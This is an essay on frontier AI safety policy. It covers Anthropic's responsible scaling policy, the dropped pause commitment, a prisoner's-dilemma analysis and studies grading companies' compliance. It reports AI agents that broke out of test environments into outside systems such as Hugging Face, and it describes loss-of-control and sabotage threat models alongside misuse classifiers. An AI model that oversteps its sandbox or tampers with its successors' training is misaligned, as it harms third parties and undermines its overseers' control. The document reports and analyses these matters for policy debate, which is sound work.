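# Responsible scaling policies and the case for and against regulating frontier AI now

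## Frontier AI, company safety policies and the question of law

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the models that companies are training to surpass them. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, calls the term a moving benchmark, since any model falls behind as better ones appear. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly lead in building such models. Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also build them, as do Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

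Since 2023 the leading developers have published policies that list the dangerous abilities they test for and the precautions they will take if a model has them. Even people who find these policies useful disagree about whether governments should turn them into law, how soon, and how much power officials would need to enforce that law.

### Catastrophic risk

The 2026 International AI Safety Report divides risks into three categories, which the Center for American Progress adopts: misuse of AI by people who want to do harm, malfunctions of the systems themselves, and systemic risks such as mass job losses. In the dispute over company policies, "catastrophic risk" refers more narrowly to events that could kill very large numbers of people or do comparable damage. That discussion focuses on mass-casualty weapons, large cyberattacks and the loss of human control over AI systems.

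*Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, a 2023 proposal by METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, gives the usual example of the weapons risk. Someone with enough training in biology could probably already build a dangerous pathogen. Lack of that training holds most would-be terrorists back, and a language model that walked them through the laboratory protocols would remove the obstacle. Cyberattacks became an official concern in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Mythos had formidable hacking abilities.

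Loss of control is harder to picture. METR described it in 2023 as a model that could acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to obstacles, so that shutting it down might become impractical. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The breach began during an internal test of the models' hacking skills, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models got into third parties' systems from test environments. These break-ins were small and far from catastrophic, but they are evidence that an agent can cross boundaries its testers believed were in place, which was mostly conjecture in 2023.

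### What a responsible scaling policy is

A responsible scaling policy (RSP) is a company's published policy linking dangerous model capabilities to the safeguards it will require. "Scaling" here means building ever more capable models. Anthropic uses the name for its own policy, though people also use it for all policies of this type, which are more generally called "safety frameworks." An RSP sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. Each threshold comes with an if-then commitment that if a model can do X, the company will have safeguard Y in place or stop. In METR's example, tests find that a model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon. The developer would then have to make sure that no user could obtain that help and that no thief could copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).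 If it could not prevent the misuse, it would not deploy the model, even inside the company. If it could not secure the weights, it would develop no further models with such abilities until it could. The promise to stop training or deployment when the required safeguards are missing is called the pause commitment.

### Promises and rules

Unless the law requires a company to follow its responsible scaling policy (RSP), the company is bound only as far as it chooses. It can amend the policy, no authority can fine it for a breach, and competitors don't have to adopt one. Regulation legally binds every company it covers and carries penalties.

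A safety commitment can be quite detailed and still be voluntary. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord on frontier models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers: internal controls, a team inside the company that checks them, an external auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire the auditor by the end of the month and to aim for a first committee review by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the law firm Baker Botts noted in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. A company that misses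 the January date risks embarrassment and White House displeasure, but the accord provides for no fine.

Binding rules for frontier AI take three main forms. A transparency law requires developers to publish and follow a safety framework and report incidents, but does not require their models to be approved. Licensing forbids developers to train or release a model until an authority approves it. Blocking power allows an authority to stop or reverse a model's training, use or release. Licensing and blocking power differ most when officials do nothing, so an understaffed agency delays safe models if it runs a licensing system and allows the release of dangerous ones if it can only block. California's SB 53 is a transparency law. In Congress, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create licensing, and the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or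 shutdown.

An American president cannot set up a licensing system alone. The legal site Just Security explained that Trump would have needed an existing statute or a new one from Congress to do so lawfully. Under his Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, developers may voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing.

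Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. OpenAI then limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, until the administration cleared a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress calls the result de facto licensing. In October its head of technology policy noted that the administration had still not published the framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). This changes the question before Congress, because officials already exercise some control over frontier models. A statute could establish published criteria and a route of appeal for that control, or end it.

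### How the dispute began

Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy on 19 September 2023. A week later METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed what such policies should contain, and credited Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, with much of the thinking behind the proposal. METR expected that wide adoption of good policies would reduce the risk of catastrophe considerably compared with business as usual. It also hoped to win support both from people who feared AI and from people who thought those fears premature. The policies would provide a mechanism for halting development if tests found dangerous abilities, but would let it continue as long as the tests found nothing. This works only if the tests are accurate, and METR warned that the science of such tests was very new.

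Some readers suspected that the policies were a way of keeping governments out. Critics argued that they would create a perception of safety, let companies go on scaling and help them shape the rules in their own favour. On 26 October METR revised its paragraph on regulation after readers worried that it would seem to recommend RSPs as a good substitute for regulation. In the revised paragraph, METR describes the policies as a first step that concerned companies can take themselves, and says it does not intend them to replace regulation "now or in the future".

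Christiano set out his own view in a post the same month. Its three claims are these:

- Voluntary policies are no substitute for regulation, because some companies will not adopt them, oversight will be inadequate, and the public should demand more safety than developers are likely to volunteer.
- Companies that adopt such policies make effective regulation easier, because they supply experience, information and some legitimacy for the idea that serious precautions may be necessary.
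- The expected risk, including some risk of a catastrophe surprisingly soon, is large enough that a sufficiently competent state would regulate immediately.

Either of these claims could be false while the other is true. The claim that company policies help bring about regulation is a prediction about politics, and Christiano wrote that he would have had significant reservations about the policies if he had believed the opposite. The claim about immediate regulation assumes a sufficiently competent state, so a critic may fully accept Christiano's estimate of the risk and still oppose regulation by existing governments. Much of the later argument is about that condition.

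### The positions in 2026

Some people who run AI companies now support Christiano's call for immediate regulation. Anthropic backed transparency laws in 2025. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the risks "are clearly here" and that it was time for more serious and binding rules, modelled on agencies such as the Federal Aviation Administration, which oversees aircraft safety. Amodei also wanted the government to have the power to block dangerous deployments. The same month, OpenAI asked for a binding national framework under which the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models, would have to test the most powerful ones before release. Both companies have an interest in the outcome. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggests that compulsory reviews would favour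 large, well-funded developers. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Senator Schiff (2026) argued for haste by pointing to social media, where Congress left private companies to regulate themselves and, in Schiff's judgement, failed.

Others would build the state's capacity first and hold back heavier restrictions. Bullock (2026), a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, and Christoph Winter call this approach "radical optionality". They argue that because nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive or how dangerous it will be, governments should acquire the means to act well later. They propose whistleblower protection, reporting duties, transparency mandates and the hiring of technical talent, all of which Bullock argues increase security without significantly hindering innovation. Supporters of immediate regulation want most of the same measures,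 but the two sides disagree over whether to add licensing or restrictive safety standards before the danger is clearer. Bullock admits that libertarians may worry that agencies will find unnecessary uses for their new powers.

The Trump administration says it will rely on the companies and on existing law. Trump has praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" and, when company leaders called for a slowdown in September, asked when the heads of an industry had ever sought regulation that could bankrupt them. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition agency, has warned that companies may use safety fears to obtain rules that work as a "moat" against competitors. The two worries are hard to reconcile, since a rule harsh enough to ruin the leading companies would hardly protect them. Ferguson has also opened an investigation into several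 AI companies under existing law. The libertarian Cato Institute, in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, shares the distrust of new government power but also distrusts the administration, which it says can already pull a model from the market with hardly any justification.

Others argue that company policies and moderate regulation are not enough and that development itself has to stop. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities or could overpower people, and a temporary pause on advanced AI development. A new advocacy group called Irreplaceable wants to halt all frontier development. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told the Associated Press that a pause would give a slow-moving Congress time to write good laws (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing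 AI's worst harms*, 2026).

Christiano is closer to this group than he seems. In a 2023 post, he accepted that a lasting, global and well-enforced pause that also covered computing hardware would reduce risk more than even very good RSPs. But he thought such a pause would be politically difficult and costly, and that a pause in the West alone might drive development to laxer countries and lead to faster catch-up later. The disagreement over whether to regulate or halt development is therefore partly about what governments could achieve, not only about how dangerous the technology is.

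### Where the law stands in December 2026

As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no statute on frontier AI. California, New York and Illinois have adopted transparency laws, and the European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The three main federal proposals are the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and allow the government to block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, and the separate AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee in late November. Eleven AI bills did clear committee over the summer, but Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none had reached the House floor.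 Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put their margins at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The Associated Press reported on 4 December that lawmakers had reached no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law, or on whether federal rules should override state rules.

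## How a responsible scaling policy works and why the pause promise was dropped

In 2023 METR named five components of a good RSP: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. It is easiest to see how they fit together in Anthropic's policy, because the company has published each version with a log of the changes. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. Suppose Anthropic has trained a new model that might be able to help someone make a biological weapon.

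### One model, from test to decision

METR's limits are capability thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, sets two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it. It reaches the higher one, which concerns new kinds of weapon, if a well-funded team could use it in place of world-leading specialists. There are perhaps a few hundred of these specialists, and their scarcity now limits such projects. Anthropic has in mind teams with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and events at least as bad as COVID-19.

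Protections have to match the people each limit concerns. Anthropic sorted its protections against misuse and theft into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered less capable models, and the stricter ASL-3 covered models that reached the lower weapons limit. Anthropic defined these two levels in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely blank, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about such models, as it explained when it announced version 3.0 of the policy (Anthropic, 2026).

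Anthropic (2026) describes on its policy updates page how it planned to stop misuse under ASL-3. Staff would vet customers who needed looser settings, such as safety testers. For everyone else, classifiers (smaller models that look for dangerous content) would check the user's prompt and then the answer as the main model wrote it, and could cut the answer off. In a slower, later check, a model that uses little compute would scan conversations and pass suspicious ones to a stronger model. Staff would also look for new jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model past its restrictions) and patch them.

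Security under ASL-3 is less ambitious. On 14 May 2025, in the month it first activated ASL-3, Anthropic amended the standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that the danger at this limit comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak that works everywhere is more likely to lead to that than a theft is. This is plausible for amateurs, but it would be a poor argument at the higher limit, where the danger is a single well-funded team with a stolen copy.

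Evaluations have to identify a dangerous model before it does harm. Anthropic at first specified its tests in advance, but from October 2024 its staff had to make a positive case that a model was still far enough from the limit. They had to repeat the full assessment whenever effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms, had grown fourfold, or after six months of accumulated improvements to a trained model. If they could not make the case, the stronger safeguards applied, even if nobody had shown the model to be dangerous. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in 2025 because it could no longer argue convincingly that the biological risk was low.

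The response is what the company does if the safeguards are not ready. For a model that could automate AI research, METR thought a policy might have to promise an indefinite pause. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who oversees the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and how it should affect training and release. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission.

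In METR's scheme, accountability measures should let outsiders check that all this happens and keep the company from changing the rules in a hurry. Anthropic's staff can report breaches anonymously, and about once a year an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its own procedures. The review does not cover substantive outcomes, so the reviewer could object that a report came late but not that a model was too dangerous to release. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Trust, and nobody outside Anthropic can veto a change or a release.

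### The pause commitment and its escape clause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic would not release the model in the example if the classifiers did not work, and it would stop training if a future model needed security it could not provide.

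The promise always had an exception, which became broader over time. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From the second version on, Anthropic could loosen them if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Ordinary competition could produce that situation. If Anthropic used this exception, it would have had to put significant effort into persuading the US government to act.

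METR's own suggested clause was more demanding. A company that wanted to keep scaling because others were doing so should first have exhausted the alternatives, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It should then tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its scaling was no longer safe, so the clause would at least have served as a warning.

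Anthropic's clause was in a footnote, and many readers thought the pause commitment was unconditional. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic did not correct them. Holden Karnofsky, who developed the idea of these policies with METR in 2023 and later led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, accepts that the company is responsible for that impression.

### What version 3.0 removed and what it added

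On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0, a complete rewrite without the pause commitment. The new policy separates the steps Anthropic will take regardless of what its competitors do from the steps it thinks the whole industry would have to take to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide steps by itself.

For a model at the lower weapons limit, what Anthropic promises to do is close to what it recommends for the industry. It will keep its ASL-3 protections or better ones, and expects them to satisfy its recommendation that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The two differ more at the higher limit. Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 over a wider range of uses, and advice to policymakers on detecting the most likely threats.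 It recommends that the industry have protection that would hold against well-resourced attackers, which probably means Security Level 4 on a scale devised by the research organisation RAND. Williams and Freund describe that level as protection against theft by states. The old policy made such protection a commitment, but Anthropic could now reach the higher limit, fall short of what it considers safe, and still comply with its policy.

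Anthropic also dropped its promise that, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, it would publish an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risks of the model pursuing its own goals. It removed nuclear and radiological weapons as risk categories, along with the references to cyber operations, which the old policy had listed only as a capability under assessment. Williams and Freund guessed that Anthropic no longer thought these likely to cause a catastrophe. Within two months, the company announced Mythos and its hacking abilities. Version 3.0 did add a category for sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, for instance inside AI companies, where a model might tamper with the training of its successors.

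Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automated research is plausibly the cause. The doubling requirement is hard to meet. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold in a year, effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling that pace would fit two years of growth into one, an 81-fold increase.

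Anthropic will delay such a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay lasts until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will also delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs. These commitments don't cover the case people worry about most, in which several companies are about equally advanced and some of them are careless. They also don't cover the model in the example, unless that model is also a superb AI researcher. In version 3.1, published in April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, and in version 3.4 it says it would "strongly consider" doing so. Williams and Freund could not tell whether it would pause if it failed to meet even the commitments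 it still makes unconditionally.

Instead of promising to pause, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers the company's public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The report must describe the risk that remains after safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. Anthropic must acknowledge a significant risk even if other companies' models make its own contribution look small. If that comparison plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. Outside review is required only if a report covers a highly capable model and is so heavily redacted that readers cannot judge its conclusions, though since April the Trust can also request a review. In July Anthropic slightly narrowed internal access to the full text, from all staff with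 ordinary clearance to at least 200 employees.

The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals against which Anthropic grades itself. The goals include a method of attacking its own safeguards that finds more weaknesses than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme, and central records of all critical development work, which AI can search for signs of sabotage. Anthropic says these are not hard commitments. By April it had met two of them. One required it only to launch "moonshot" research projects on security, not to succeed at them, and Anthropic replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects.

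### Anthropic's three reasons

The first reason was that the tests did not give clear answers. Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but those passes do not establish that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a large trial in a physical laboratory to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. For research ability, Anthropic judged in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out had become harder and more subjective than it liked.

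This undermines the original design. METR and Anthropic had imagined that a test would show danger, the company would stop, and the evidence would persuade governments and competitors to take similar precautions. Instead, Anthropic went through a long period in which it could not rule danger out. A company can deal with that by taking precautions early, as Anthropic did with ASL-3, as long as they are not too burdensome. But being unable to rule danger out is a much weaker reason for an entire industry to stop training than a test that shows danger.

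Anthropic's second reason was the political climate. It had hoped that governments would be ready to coordinate by the time models reached the higher levels. In February it wrote that policy had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that talk of safety had yet to gain traction at the federal level. That description already looks dated, given the September accord and the bills now in Congress. Anthropic revised the policy four times between February and July without restoring the pause commitment, and has not revised it since.

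The third reason was that no company could provide the higher safeguards alone. Anthropic cited RAND's Security Level 5, which is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable cyber powers. RAND calls this level "currently not possible" and thinks reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. But the standard that Anthropic moved from its commitments to its recommendations was Level 4, and the RAND passage does not show that Level 4 is out of reach. Karnofsky makes the argument more carefully. Anthropic's leaders thought the higher thresholds might well be reached within about two years, and he sees no plausible way to withstand state-backed attackers by then without pausing or giving security so much priority that the effect would be much the same. So the real objection to Level 4 is that meeting it would make Anthropic fall behind its competitors.

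Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it was sure to comply. It said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

### Karnofsky's defence and GovAI's verdict

Karnofsky pushed for version 3.0 for about a year and does not regard it as a sad necessity. He says a voluntary pause was never a core aim of these policies, which were meant to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that regulators could later adopt, and to build agreement about the risks. He thinks the record supports him on the first aim. Robustness to jailbreaks was a hard but achievable target, and including it in the policy got many busy departments to work toward it. ASL-4 looked unachievable, so it did not create comparable urgency.

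His most interesting claim is that the pause commitment was damaging Anthropic's judgement. If staff concluded that a model had crossed a high threshold, the company would have had to stop, at enormous cost and in his view with little public benefit. He felt great pressure to find that models lacked the ability in question, or that safeguards were on track. He does not think anyone at Anthropic made an unreasonable call. Even so, his account is inside testimony about a weakness of any self-enforced threshold, which is that the people who interpret the test results are also the ones a bad result would hurt. That weakness is as much a reason to have someone else interpret the results as it is to drop the commitment.

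He also doubts that a pause by one company would work as a warning. He expects that if Anthropic had paused in the political climate of early 2026, it would have looked alarmist, and its competitors would have found it easier to raise money and recruit. He accepts that a unilateral pause might be right one day, but has little confidence that anyone can specify the conditions in advance.

Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of the change and became more positive as they studied it. They still think it makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a pause commitment would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, while Anthropic can admit to high risk in a Risk Report and justify going ahead without causing the same reaction. They worry that other companies will copy the retreat without the reporting. The reporting also depends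 on Anthropic, which sets the goals, grades its progress and decides what to redact. They would have liked more unconditional promises, such as minimum spending on the Roadmap's goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability.

They changed their minds after considering the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and honoured it, but by its own reasoning it would then have fallen behind and lost its ability to do safety research. It could have kept the commitment and later used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little to the danger. Or it could drop the commitment and explain why. They prefer the last option, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They also value the reports on internal models, which no other frontier company provides in a structured way, and note that Anthropic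 has not lowered any safeguard already in place.

In March they also argued that a company which blames a collective-action problem should campaign for the regulation that would solve it, and that Anthropic was doing less of this than its own argument called for. Three months later Amodei was calling for binding rules, which answers that criticism.

### The race as a game between two companies

A collective-action problem exists when each party does better by acting selfishly, although all would be better off if none did. In a simple game that represents Anthropic's version, companies A and B each decide whether to pause or proceed with a risky AI model. If both pause, each gets a payoff of 3, because the danger falls and neither loses ground. If only one pauses, it gets 0 and the other gets 4 because it takes the lead. If both proceed, each gets 1. The numbers are illustrative, and only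 their order and rough spacing matter. The table lists A's payoff first, and its two right-hand columns subtract a fine of 2 from any company that proceeds.

| | B pauses | B proceeds | B pauses (fine of 2) | B proceeds (fine of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A proceeds** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 | −1, −1 |

Without the fine, A should proceed whatever it expects B to do, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if B pauses and 1 instead of 0 if B proceeds. B reasons the same way, so both proceed and get 1 when they could have had 3 by pausing. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which is how Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies' position. A promise to pause changes the payoffs in the table only if there is a penalty for breaking it, and for a voluntary policy that penalty is embarrassment.

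With the fine, A now does better by pausing, whatever B does. If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 2 by proceeding. If B proceeds, A gets 0 by pausing and −1 by proceeding. The same is true for B, so two selfish companies both pause and get 3 each without trusting one another, and neither pays the fine. Any fine above 1 would work, because without a fine a company gains 1 by proceeding in either case.

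The fine can fail to deter if companies don't expect to pay it every time. Its expected cost is the amount multiplied by the chance of paying, so a fine of 2 deters only if that chance is above one half. An agency that lacks the staff to detect violations, or the will to punish them, leaves the companies in the original game.

Foreign developers are a harder problem. Suppose a competitor beyond the reach of the law keeps going, so that a joint pause is worth only 1 to each domestic company. With the other numbers unchanged, a company now gains 3 by proceeding while the other pauses, and a fine of 2 no longer stops it. A fine of 4 would, but the two companies would then be no better off than if both had raced. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, believes that making the risk very small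 would take many years of slowdown, and that this probably requires an agreement with China.

Karnofsky rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the industry. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would see anyone else's pause only as an opportunity. A company in second place may not want a joint pause, because it would keep the company there, and for such a company the payoff of 3 in the table is too high. If he is right, voluntary coordination is even less likely than the game suggests, and a law would need a larger penalty.

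The payoff table also covers only the companies. It leaves out the people who would die in a catastrophe and the patients who would have benefited from a model that was safe all along. The game also assumes that everyone knows the model is risky. A fine can change what companies want to do, but somebody still has to decide when proceeding is an offence, using the same ambiguous tests that made Anthropic's thresholds unworkable.

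### Acting alone in November 2026

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Anthropic delayed it to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident prompted the decision and that Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

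Nine months after dropping the pause commitment, Anthropic held back a training run because its safeguards were not good enough. The old policy was supposed to produce this kind of delay, but this one happened without it. Karnofsky had predicted that no frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a responsible scaling policy. That prediction still stands, since Amodei presented the delay as a recent decision to hold the company to a higher standard, not as the result of a threshold.

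People disagree about how much time the delay gained. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" among companies that are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the AI Futures Project's median estimate that it will set back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by two to three days, roughly a twentieth of the delay's length. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic has continued its research, which the group's other estimates suggest matters more. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. If it did this throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development, the group expects that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar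 work by about four weeks.

These figures come from a model of AI progress with wide uncertainty, and they measure only delay. Six weeks of security work could make a theft less likely even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same day. But two to three days is a discouraging result for a company hoping to slow the whole field by acting alone, and it is close to what one would expect from Anthropic's argument about collective action.

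OpenAI has also stopped work at times. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face breach forced the company to pause training in July. In late September it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's within months of the first RSP, but a breach and staff objections prompted these two halts.

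Outsiders have no good way to check any of this. In the comments on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one person asked whether Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one set of models and be spending the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the delay were a cover for racing ahead, an insider would probably blow the whistle. Discussing earlier slowdowns in September, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, had already told Fortune (2026) that frontier AI development needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions.

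Amodei still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded it could not build AI safely. Zvi Mowshowitz writes on his blog, thezvi, that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would reach that conclusion. The old pause commitment named the abilities that would trigger it, whereas this one depends on Anthropic changing its mind about whether it can build AI safely.

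## Whether companies keep their own safety policies

Anthropic dropped its pause commitment before it had to honour it, so nobody knows whether the company would have paused. Other promises have come due, but an outsider can judge whether a company kept one only if the promise was specific enough to break and there is some evidence of what the company did. That evidence is usually missing, because companies publish their policies but much less about how they carry them out. The 2026 International AI Safety Report also found that outsiders can check very little of this.

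### What the frameworks promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the twelve frameworks that companies published after promising to do so at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. Its researchers, from the French risk-management nonprofit SaferAI, took 65 criteria from how aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries handle risk. They scored each framework from 0% (no mention of the matter) to 100% (the highest possible standard). The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance.

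Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. A company that copied the best provision any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion would score 54%, so the newness of the field cannot fully explain the low scores.

Vague wording makes these documents hard to enforce. Most companies write "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major steps such as pausing development, which makes their commitments almost impossible to break. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Seven scored zero on involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic gave any detail about an executive responsible for risk.

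A low grade doesn't prove that a company is careless. Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, so they gave no credit for safety work that a company describes elsewhere. Google DeepMind made this complaint about an earlier round of the grading, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). The choice of documents clearly affects the ranking. Meta scores one point higher than Google DeepMind here, but AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that covers more of what companies do, gives DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. A company also gets credit for having a threshold even if it is too high to catch anything dangerous. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third. The highest score went to version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic has since replaced.

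Some breaches are easy to prove because a document is missing. Six companies that had made the Seoul promise, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had published no framework when Stelling and colleagues finished their work. xAI did publish one, in which it promised to share test results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the report where developers normally put those results. Grok 4 also exceeded the thresholds for hacking ability in xAI's draft framework. A month after releasing the model, xAI published the final version without those thresholds.

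### The promises to the White House

Sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, including to let outsiders attack their models to find flaws, to protect model weights and to share information about dangers. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a second group of researchers, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), tried to measure whether the companies had kept these commitments, using 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company got a point for an indicator if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, were enough to show that it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 pairings of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

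The average company scored 53%. OpenAI did best with 83% and Apple worst with 13%. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where eleven companies got nothing and the average was 17%. (The body of the paper gives 22.9%, but the scores it reports for individual companies are only consistent with the lower figure.)

Eight companies appear in both studies.

| Company | White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Safety framework (Stelling and colleagues) |
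|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

The companies rank in nearly the same order in both columns, but their scores are far apart. Wang and colleagues gave a point for adequate public evidence of an action, whereas the SaferAI team judged how complete a company's plan was by the standards of a nuclear plant. Someone who wants to call the industry responsible and someone who wants to call it reckless can each cite a score from this table.

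The White House scores also have problems. A company that publishes nothing about a commitment fails it, although only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and companies have good reasons not to describe how they guard their model weights. The 17% therefore measures disclosure as much as security. Other scores are too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they don't generate either. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. Wang and colleagues concede that some commitments were so vague that they may not mean much.

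The scores also don't measure whether the promises changed what companies did. Every company reported what its models can do, but a company that sells models would do that anyway. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' ordinary business was closer to the commitments. Measuring the effect of a promise would require comparing companies that made it with similar companies that did not.

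### A comparison from the chemical industry

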